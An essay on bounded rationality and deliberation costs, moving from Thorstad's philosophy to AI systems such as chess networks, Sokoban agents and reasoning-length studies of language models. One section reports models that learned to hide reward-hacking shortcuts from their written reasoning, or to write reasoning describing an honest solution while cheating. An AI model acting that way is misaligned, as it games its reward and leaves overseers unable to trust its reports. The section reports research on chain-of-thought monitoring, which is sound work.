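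Thorstad's main objection uses a question that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. Given that the bat is $1.00 more than the ball, what is the ball's price? Many intelligent people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People seem to go wrong by reading "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00".

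Psychologists first thought that these people weren't watching for mistakes. Later experiments suggest that they were, because people take longer over this question than over a version without the trap, and feel less sure of their answers. They still use the quick method, and Thorstad argues that this can be rational.

Suppose a quick method gets 95 out of 100 easy-looking problems right. Each wrong answer loses 10 points, and each careful calculation loses 1. Calculating every time loses 100 points, while trusting the quick method loses 50. It is therefore better to trust the quick method, even though five answers will be wrong.

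On the indirect view, someone who follows this policy and answers 10 cents answers rationally, and would also be rational to bet on that answer. Thorstad would say that they controlled their thinking rationally but that the thinking and the answer were irrational. He is more convincing about the answer than about the thinking. The quick method does well on problems that look easy and badly on problems worded like this one, so whether it is a bad method depends on which problems we group together. But the irrationality of the answer is enough for his objection, since anyone who gives that answer already has the information that rules it out.

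A defender of Simon could insist that 10 cents is a rational answer that happens to be wrong. Indirection's implication about wasteful thinking is harder to defend. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a later paper on inquiry, Thorstad describes Gertrude, who runs security for a shop and has seventeen hours of video of a suspected thief. The first hour is extremely convincing, but she watches the other sixteen before concluding that the suspect is guilty. Her inquiry was irrational because it wasted two working days. If beliefs inherit their status from the inquiry behind them, her belief is irrational too, although she has more than enough evidence for it.

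### Good enough

Another way to excuse the hotel booking is to lower the standard for a right act. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if it is good enough, even if another would have been better. Slote uses satisficing as a standard for judging acts, whereas the traveller uses it as a method of searching. Thorstad illustrates the appeal of Slote's standard with a shelf of artisanal vinegars. If only the best bottle counts as the right choice, a shopper must spend half an hour choosing or will probably choose wrongly.

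Slote's standard was supposed to spare people effort, but his own example shows that it also excuses them when doing better would take no more effort. A woman puts her house on the market at a price she finds satisfactory, although she could get more without extra delay or risk. Suppose she asks $300,000 and could have had $310,000. By Slote's standard she has done nothing wrong. Thorstad replies that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. The effort of deliberating can't excuse her, because she already knows about the higher price.

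The lower standard also implies that the traveller has no reason to reconsider. But people who learn that they have booked the wrong room or borrowed too much don't usually defend the choice. They say they thought about it sensibly, and they change it if they can. This is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests, since a person can withdraw a choice that was rational when they made it.

In 1983, Jon Elster used satisficing to answer the regress. As Thorstad describes the proposal, the agent decides at some level to stop deliberating and settles for something good enough. Thorstad agrees that the agent should stop somewhere, but says that a solution has to argue for this. An agent who stops thinking has no guarantee of doing well enough. To satisfice, the traveller also needs a price limit, an order in which to look at hotels, and some idea of when to relax the limit. People often think about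 these things, and they could also think about how to think about them.

Elster could answer that the traveller may have a price limit in mind without having chosen it. The regress would then stop because the limit was an unchosen habit, not because it set a lower standard. It would stop just as soon for somebody who followed the best possible policy out of habit.

### A standard for each level

Thorstad's alternative, level separation, applies a maximising standard directly to acts, to ways of deliberating and to ways of choosing how to deliberate. Each is rational if no other available option of its kind has a higher expected utility. The effort of thinking counts against the deliberation but not against the act. On this view, the traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally, and it is never rational to act irrationally. Thorstad thinks Knight's remark is tempting because people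 want to credit the thinking and mistakenly credit the act as well.

Suppose the agent who reads only short contracts leaves a long one unread and takes the sure 10, but the contract is worth 16.

| What we judge | What the agent did | Alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Took A, worth 10 | Accept B, worth 16 | Irrational |
| The deliberation | Left long contracts unread, for an average of 10 | Read them, for an average of 9 | Rational |
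| The choice of method | Followed the habit, for an average of 11 | Calculate each time, for an average of 10.7 | Rational |

The verdict on the act assumes that the unread terms count as part of the agent's evidence. It concerns this one contract, while the other verdicts concern averages. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, explains that a method's performance in a single case is largely luck, so we should look at its performance across similar problems. An agent with the best policy will therefore act irrationally on about a quarter of all contracts, the long ones worth 16.

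According to level separation, an agent faces several problems, but only at levels where it has real options. A person can choose between hotels, between ways of searching, and perhaps between ways of picking a way to search, but probably controls little above that. Each problem has its own answer, which may be to do nothing. Even if somebody could deliberate at the twelfth level, it might be best not to, because the thinking would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

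People can also face these problems without picturing them. Thorstad mentions an increasingly popular view that we control our thinking largely by responding to feelings, such as a feeling that an answer isn't right.

The regress is then harmless because the verdict at one level doesn't depend on the verdict at the level above. Premise 3 requires a rational decision about method before every rational decision, so the agent has no first step. Under level separation, the traveller can search rationally without having considered how to search, or after considering it badly. A method's value still depends on the acts it leads to, but the value of those acts depends only on the hotel rooms, so there is no regress of value. Thorstad allows that some Bayesians may think we face infinitely many problems. Even then, each problem would have its own answer, and no final level would have to justify the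 rest.

This also makes Mongin's proof less troubling. A rule for output and a rule for choosing such rules address different questions, so the firm can know how much to produce even if its rules never converge.

### Which options are real?

The philosopher Jennifer Carr objected in 2022 that theories of limited agents have no principled way to decide which limitations to hold fixed. We make allowances for people who process information slowly but not for people who overrate their own driving, and she thinks we could have drawn the line elsewhere. Thorstad answers that we should hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but a person's methods and beliefs are not.

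This line is reasonably clear, but it makes the standard severe. The agent without the habit calculates whether to read each contract. Nothing in its architecture prevents it from simply reading the short ones, so that seems to be a real option, and calculating is worse by 0.3. Its choice of method is then irrational, even though it can't identify the better method without calculating. Appealing to the agent's evidence doesn't make the standard less severe, because the payoffs and costs it knows already imply which policy is best.

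By a maximising standard, even the hotel search may be as irrational as the booking, because it may not have been the best search available. A traveller who relaxed the five-mile limit for very cheap rooms might do slightly better for hardly any more effort. Thorstad rejects "good enough" as a standard for acts but seems to need something like it for deliberation.

*Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) develops the view into a general theory of rational inquiry. In a symposium on the book (Syndicate, *Symposium Introduction*), Z Quanbeck objects that the theory's maximising standard is too demanding because it counts everything of value, not just what the agent wants. Someone reading celebrity gossip could nearly always be learning how to help others instead, so the standard makes most people's inquiries irrational, however efficient they are. Quanbeck suggests also recognising other kinds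 of rationality, such as how well an inquiry serves the inquirer's own goals.

Thorstad replies that every maximising theory is hard to comply with, and that people can often identify good options when they can't identify the best. He doubts that adding kinds of rationality would help, since it may be no easier to work out what best serves one's own goals. He also mentions treating rationality as a matter of degree, as Icard does. That is probably the best way to save the verdict on the hotel search, since the search could then be highly rational without being perfect. But some of the bookings it leads to would also be fairly rational, so the contrast between good thinking and bad acts would be weaker.

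Another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, Alexandra Peláez, points out that someone can investigate a conspiracy theory well, by weighing the evidence carefully, even if the investigation is a waste of time. Thorstad answers that an investigation can be good of its kind without being one the person should have undertaken. So careful deliberation can still be irrational, as in Gertrude's case.

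### Blaming the borrower

Thorstad thinks we can blame somebody for an irrational act even if it came from the best thinking available to them. In his example, a mother is busy working out how to pay for food, educate her children and keep the lights on. She takes out a loan without giving it enough thought, can't repay it, and the family loses its home. He thinks she divided her attention rationally but that her family can blame her for the loan. He infers that the act was irrational, since otherwise she wouldn't be blameworthy.

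It is far from obvious that she deserves blame. In an earlier paper, *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021), Thorstad himself proposed that an intention formed through praiseworthy inquiry typically isn't blameworthy. He could answer that the mother's case isn't typical, or that her thinking was rational without being praiseworthy, but he would have to explain why. Weirich would use the same link between irrationality and blame to reach the opposite conclusion, that the effort of thinking can excuse the mother and her choice is then not irrational.

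Thorstad's later example, in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, is gentler. Fatima is shopping while she worries about unpaid bills and how to heat her house. She judges that one brand of beans is better value because she recognises it. Suppose her brand costs $1.20 for 400 grams and the other costs $1.25 for 500. She has noticed all four numbers but hasn't done the division, which would show that her brand costs 30 cents per 100 grams and the other 25. Her judgement goes against her evidence, so it may well be irrational, but Thorstad thinks it would be "downright mean-spirited" to dwell on that. She could have avoided the mistake only by taking attention away from more important problems.

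The simplest way to reconcile these examples is to say that people can act irrationally without deserving blame. *Inquiry Under Bounds* allows for this. As Jeremy Shipley explains in the Syndicate symposium, the book exempts blame from the maximising standard, because blaming an innocent person to appease a mob is wrong even if it has the best results. This change is compatible with level separation, but it means that the family's anger no longer shows that the loan was irrational.

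Whether we judge the act or the thinking can matter in practice. Thorstad imagines somebody who believes it is unjust for people to lose their homes except through their own irrational choices. If the relevant choice is taking the loan, the mother has no complaint. If it is how she divided her attention, she has been treated unfairly unless somebody houses her. Thorstad recommends giving the thinking at least as much emphasis as the act in most contexts, and counts this as part of level separation.

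### What should the lifeguard do?

Separate verdicts may leave an agent without overall advice. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, a lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide, scans the water and goes to save the closest. Her evidence favoured saving someone else first, perhaps because the closest was swimming strongly. Thorstad says she decided as she ought to, because speed mattered, but formed an intention she ought not to have. She might reasonably ask which of these standards to follow.

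The same worry arises for global consequentialism, the family of moral theories that level separation comes from. Ord, in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, says these theories assess acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences. The blog post *Evaluative Non-Integration* (2008) illustrates the conflict with a father whose love for his son is for the best overall but sometimes leads him to help his son when he could have helped strangers more. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, calls this sort of complaint the inconsistency objection and defends the theory against it.

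One could avoid the conflict by judging only acts, as *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* recommends for consequentialists. This might work for motives, but it helps less with deliberation, because deliberating is itself an act.

The two verdicts on the lifeguard are consistent, since one is about how she decides and the other is about whom she saves. She could satisfy both by scanning quickly and happening to pick the right swimmer, but she can't rely on that. She can't follow the advice "Save whoever your evidence favours" until she has worked out who that is, which would take longer than she ought to spend. While she is deciding, she can use only advice about how to decide. Once she has finished, she should save whoever seems to need it most, and only someone who has had more time to think will be able to see the mistake.

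If we want one overall verdict, we can add up the results of the thinking and the act. Level separation allows this, and in the example of the two offers the contract-reading habit has the highest total. Shipley asks whether conflict between levels is a bug or a feature, and suggests that the answer may depend on whether we expect a theory to resolve dilemmas or only to reveal them. The conflict doesn't require the agent to deliberate at another level, which is enough to stop the deliberation regress.

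### Matching F(P) and choosing the right can

F(P) also measures the total after subtracting the effort of thinking, so level separation resembles Weatherson's view. Both judge a way of deliberating by how well it does, and neither requires the agent to work out that that way is best. They disagree about the act. If an agent leaves a long contract unread and misses the 16, Weatherson considers it simply rational because it follows the best procedure, while Thorstad holds that it deliberated rationally but chose the wrong offer.

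Weatherson's standard therefore resembles indirection and has a similar problem with the bat-and-ball question. If the best policy is to trust quick answers to easy-looking questions, someone who follows it and answers 10 cents seems rational. Weatherson could reply that the best policy would make an exception for questions worded like this one, but following a policy with enough exceptions would take as much effort as calculating the answer.

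The chickpea case is harder for Thorstad. When David takes a can from the shelf, one of the others is almost certainly very slightly better. If he picks at random from twenty cans, he has a one in twenty chance of taking the best. So by a maximising standard for acts, his choice is nearly always irrational, even though there is no more sensible way to shop. Thorstad can say that the act is only very slightly irrational, but it is odd to find any fault with it.

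Even the one lucky can in twenty might not count as a rational choice. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a blog post summarising his book's theory, Thorstad says that an act is rational only if the agent does it in response to the reasons that make it right. His example in *Inquiry and the epistemic* is Mudge, who tosses a coin to decide whether to save a drowning child. The coin lands heads and she saves the child. She intended what she ought to have intended, but not rationally, because she was responding to the coin.

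This requirement excludes lucky guesses, as Weatherson's demand for a non-accidental match does. It also means the levels aren't completely separate, since whether an act is rational depends partly on how the agent arrived at it. But the regress doesn't return, because an agent can respond to a reason without first deciding to. Thorstad doesn't think Fatima has to be aware of her method or her reasons for using it, so an agent acting from habit could also meet the requirement, provided the habit responds to the effort of reading and not to a dislike of long documents.

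## Judging the rationality of AI systems

So far, we have had to stipulate in an example whether an agent calculates or acts from habit, or infer it from behaviour. Researchers can check more directly when the agent is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers through many small changes that improve the network's results. The network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations, change them, and see what happens to the output.

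### Chess without search

A conventional chess engine searches through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and picks the move that leads to the best positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to match the results of search without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had a leading engine, Stockfish 16, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with a twentieth of a second for each estimate. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it makes one prediction for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

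| Player | Searches while playing? | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | No | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Large network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, a twentieth of a second per move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

The large network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish is still clearly better. Its rating is 414 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 92 per cent in a match against the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't be working like Block's lookup table.

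The network matches a searching engine quite well on single moves but less well over a whole game. Stockfish reports how many moves away a forced checkmate is, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning. The network therefore can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it has no memory of its previous move. In an overwhelming position it sometimes drifts from one winning plan to another and can end up drawing or even losing. Each move is fine on its own, so the fault appears only in the sequence. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win.

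### Looking ahead inside the network

A network with no search program around it might still do something like search in its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for this in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with a search program, by studying the network alone.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network is given only the starting position. Its activations for h4 should matter to its choice if it has looked ahead to the rook move, but not much if it picks the knight move because such moves tend to be good.

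Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example), the average effect was enough to lower the network's probability for the right move from 50 per cent to 13. The most influential of the other squares, excluding those where the first move landed or the position had been altered, would have lowered it only to about 37.

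They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first's. Deleting that link could cut the probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much bigger effect than deleting the component's other 4,095 links together. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from the activations. It identified the third move correctly 92 per cent of the time.

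The probe shows only that the network contains the information, which it may never use. The copying experiment shows that the choice of move depends on what the network stores about a later square, and deleting the link shows one route by which the later move affects the present one. Together these results are good evidence that the network calculates, at least in these positions. Jenner and colleagues chose the positions to make this likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't.

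Following one line of play also falls short of a full search, which compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot with the position.

Sometimes the network works out the right move and plays another, unlike the conscious or unaware calculator, which does the sum and acts on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer would have chosen if it had been the last. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer produced the solution but the final output was different, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved. Many of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

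The look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles, and a probe could still read the third move up to 79 per cent of the time. The failures arose in the last layers, which increasingly favour safe moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, against 26 per cent of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000, the same change gained 519 puzzles and lost 129, so favouring safe moves had sometimes helped.

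Leela's network learns to copy the results of a search, but its preference for safe moves on the forgotten puzzles doesn't seem to come from that search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move. Training would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

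### A network that stops to think

The clearest example of a network deciding how long to think comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network in these studies learned by trial and error, without being given a model of what its moves would do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes that grew forwards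 from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network would abandon a route that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could get the agent to follow a different plan by altering the network's representations of these pushes.

They needed that last step because probes can be misleading. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had reported that most probes predicted the agent's behaviour well, but only the one for box directions gave strong control over it.

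Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where the network keeps its plan. They sorted 96 sets of activations into 59 that seemed to hold routes and 37 that didn't. Erasing what the first group had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the second group. Doing the same to only 37 randomly chosen sets from the first group, to match the size of the second, still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. Editing the activations for box and agent movements changed the agent's next move as intended 88.1 per cent of the time.

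The network plans, but it doesn't calculate everything that a good plan takes into account. Each step in training lost the agent 0.1 points, so shorter routes are better. The network extends several routes at once, a few squares at a time, and the first to connect a box with a target tends to suppress the others. That route is usually the shortest, though the network doesn't measure and compare lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this process to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So the network computes a route, but its tendency to take short ones merely matches the optimum.

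The same seems to be true of its thinking time. The 2024 study found that the agent often pauses for a few steps before it moves, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. Showing the network the first position ten times, which gives it extra time at the start, raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7 per cent. A pause loses 0.1 points like any other step, so there is a real penalty for deliberating, and the network has a policy about when to accept it. None of these studies found that the network calculates whether a pause is worth the 0.1 points. It appears to calculate how to move the boxes but to pause out of habit, like the agent that reads short contracts without asking whether to.

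### How long language models think

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Many current models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each token takes time and money, so the model, its developer or its user has to determine how long the chain should be.

Part of that decision is usually a setting. Google Cloud's documentation lists levels from MINIMAL to HIGH for its Gemini 3 models and recommends MINIMAL for simple tasks that wouldn't benefit from extensive reasoning. The newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen also has an XHIGH level for the hardest work in mathematics, science and software. The developer sets a default, the user can change it, and the model determines how much it writes within that level. This ends the regress for the model because somebody else chooses the level, but the user now has to know which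 tasks wouldn't benefit from more reasoning.

Another approach, described in *When2Think* (2026), is to train the model to decide whether to answer directly or reason first, and how much to reason. The paper's tests on mathematics problems measured how often the model chose each mode, how many tokens it used and how often it was right. The method doesn't require the model to work out that its learned policy for deliberating is the best one.

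Reasoning helps on average. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a set of tests of conversational ability, turning on reasoning raised the scores of two models on most tests. The average output of Gemma-4-31B grew from 344 tokens to about 1,270, and that of Qwen-3.6-27B from 372 to about 2,050. Gemma scored 3.84 per cent higher than Qwen despite its shorter output, so a longer chain of thought does not guarantee a better answer.

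To find out when extra thinking stops helping, one has to vary its length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) does this by force. If the model tries to finish early, the experimenters add the word "Wait" so that it carries on, and when it reaches the limit they cut it off and make it answer. The gain from more thinking after t tokens is

Acc(t + 500) − Acc(t)

where Acc(t) is the share of questions the model gets right with a limit of t. At first the extra tokens turn more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. Around 7,000 tokens the balance tips, and it tips sooner on easy problems.

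That is the point where more thinking becomes harmful even if tokens are free. If tokens have a cost, the model should stop earlier, at Baumol and Quandt's point, where the benefit of another 500 tokens no longer exceeds their cost. The experiment also forced the model to keep thinking, and it might have stopped before thinking became harmful if left alone.

Other evidence suggests that it often wouldn't. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tests six models and finds the point in each chain of thought at which answering would have given the highest accuracy. Depending on the model, 41.1 to 74.4 per cent of the chain came after that point, and answering at the end instead lowered accuracy by 5.64 to 13.40 percentage points.

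| Questions | Share of thinking after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

The extra thinking mainly wastes tokens on the mathematics questions but does real damage on the science questions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes harmful overthinking from merely verbose overthinking, and finds that models continue long after the right answer could first be recovered from what they have written.

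These measures probably make the models look less rational than they are. The experimenters find the peak afterwards, when they already know the right answers. A model could always stop as soon as it had the right answer only if it knew that the answer was right. Expecting this of a model means expecting it to solve O, Weatherson's problem of doing what will in fact turn out best.

Suppose a model's first answer is right 80 per cent of the time, and checking corrects half of the wrong answers but spoils one in forty of the right ones. Checking then adds 10 points of accuracy and removes 2, raising it from 80 per cent to 88. If the tokens are cheap, the model should check every time. But an experimenter would count the checking as redundant in the 80 per cent of cases where the first answer was already right, and as harmful in the 2 per cent where it spoiled that answer.

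Chance also adds to the apparent loss. Suppose accuracy stays at 80 per cent throughout the chain, and somebody estimates it at twenty points, using ten independent trial answers at each. About nine times in ten, at least one point will score ten out of ten, and accuracy will seem to decline after it. Some of the decline seems real, because the October study found that later steps that changed accuracy lowered it more often than they raised it. A fairer test would compare the models with stopping rules that use only what a model has written so far.

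Models can also write a great deal while thinking too little about a promising idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong answers used 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often, or about 60 per cent more often per token. Hard problems would produce long chains, many switches and wrong answers anyway, so the figures don't show that switching caused the wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (2026) treats some switching as necessary and trains models to persist with promising lines, which seems a more sensible aim than a shorter chain, since the number of tokens alone doesn't show whether a model used them well.

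### Guessing and declining

A model also has to decide whether to answer at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, counts right answers in a model's favour and wrong ones against it, while declining to answer costs nothing. If right and wrong answers count equally and an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth

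p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so the best policy is to answer when p is more than a half. The model needn't have estimated p, or have any idea why it declined. The test scores a judgement about the model's own limits entirely by what the model does, as an externalist would.

The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Among an earlier generation of models, the lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists are 0 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus and 25 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, all made by Anthropic. The comparison isn't exact, because the two Opus models reasoned before answering and Haiku didn't. Even the most accurate model in the same results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered only 56 per cent of the questions correctly.

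A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of a hundred questions. Under the firm's scoring, it should answer them all, which would give on average 60 right answers, 40 wrong ones and a score of 20. Its hallucination rate would then be 100 per cent, because it never declined. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would also score zero.

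The choice of model also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right and 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 50 right and 2 wrong and declines 48. Their hallucination rates, measured as the share of wrong answers among the questions they didn't get right, are 60 and 4 per cent. If a wrong answer cancels one right answer, they score 68 and 48, so the first is better. If it cancels five, they score 20 and 40, so the second is better. Someone could reasonably choose the first model for help with a pub quiz and the second for help with a prescription.

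The rate also doesn't distinguish a model that knows it is guessing from one that is sincerely mistaken. Artificial Analysis did check for a cruder way of matching, memorising the test. It publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and in October 2026 the 86 models it compared scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Reasons in writing

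An internalist wants a justification as well as a good score, and a chain of thought seems a good place to look for one. It may even be better than a person's explanation, which usually comes afterwards. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's written reasoning can be a working part of its computation. Training shapes this reasoning through its contribution to a good final answer, much as it shapes activations, rather than by grading it directly.

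That holds only if nobody grades it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

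If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, though apparently in fewer words. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other run.

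A model's reasoning may become less revealing even when only its answers are penalised. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers gave models simple tasks and penalised them for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

Written reasoning that omits something is still better than reasoning that gives a false account. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on open models that learned to cheat during training. In some runs, the researchers added a standard penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing. The models trained in those runs cheated while their written reasoning described a genuine solution. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning close to what an honest model would write, while the reward for cheating changed the answer.

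These models resemble an employee who skips long contracts and gives a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with why. The text contains a justification that isn't the model's reason. An internalist could answer that the real reason is somewhere in the activations, and so is available to the model. By that standard, Leela's network also has reasons available whenever a middle layer contains the right move, and it seems a stretch to say that the network has a point of view.

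Also, a chain of thought is mostly about the problem, rather than about how much to think about it. Even when a model writes that it should check its work, it seldom explains why the check is worth the tokens or why it didn't check twice. So even a completely honest chain of thought would usually justify the answer without explaining why the model thought as much as it did.

### Three readings of the same record

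Suppose checking its work raises a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 88, but on one question the model changes a right answer to a wrong one after checking.

An externalist such as Weatherson would ask whether always checking is the best policy for questions of this kind. If it is, the model was rational but unlucky, even if its transcript gives no reasons for checking. Good reasons in a transcript wouldn't make a model with a worse policy rational.

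An internalist would want to know the model's stated reasons for the check and for changing its answer. If the transcript contains a good reason for both, that counts in the model's favour, but after the Argon run nobody should take the transcript at face value. The internalist may have to suspend judgement until somebody finds out whether the written reasons influenced the answer.

Someone who accepts level separation would judge the checking rational, since it helps on average, but the final answer irrational if the model's written working already supported its first answer. This is the most useful reading for somebody trying to improve the model, because it places the fault in how the model revised its answer rather than in the checking. A developer who saw only the wrong answer and the long transcript might train the model to stop sooner and return its accuracy to 80 per cent.

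The three views divide differently over the forgotten chess puzzles. According to level separation, the network again deliberated well and acted badly, since it had already worked out the winning move. The externalist can't excuse the move so easily this time, because a slight change to the same network solved more puzzles without adding any thinking time. A better policy was therefore available, at least for puzzles. It may not be better in ordinary games, where preferring safe moves may win more often than it loses. For the internalist, the network seems irrational if its middle layers count as its point of view, and otherwise it isn't the sort of thing that needs a justification.

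### What a test leaves open

A network that has matched the best policy on every test may have learned a different policy that gives the same answers on those tests. Suppose we train a network to decide which contracts to read, and all the long contracts in training are dense with text. It might learn to skip contracts with a lot of text or to skip contracts with a lot of pages. We couldn't tell which from ten thousand perfect decisions on similar contracts. The difference would show only when the network was given a long contract that was mostly photographs, and by then it might already be in use.

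More tests of the same kind don't help with this. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 contracts drawn at random, we can be fairly sure its error rate on such contracts is below 0.03 per cent, but we have learned almost nothing about its error rate on other kinds of contracts. Leela's network had played well in a huge number of training games, and it still misses forced checkmates in positions those games probably never reached.

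Looking inside a network can reveal such a problem earlier, but finding the right calculation there isn't enough to predict what the network will do. We also need to know what else affects the output and when it overrides that calculation. Someone who found the look-ahead in Leela and stopped there would have wrongly predicted that it always plays the checkmates it finds.

A calculation that controls behaviour may still work only on a limited range of problems. The Sokoban network does plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues trained it on boards ten squares wide. On a board forty squares wide, the routes are longer and its plans tend to break down before they are complete. Because the researchers knew which of the network's numbers extend a route, they could multiply those numbers by 1.4, and the network then solved a puzzle on the larger board.
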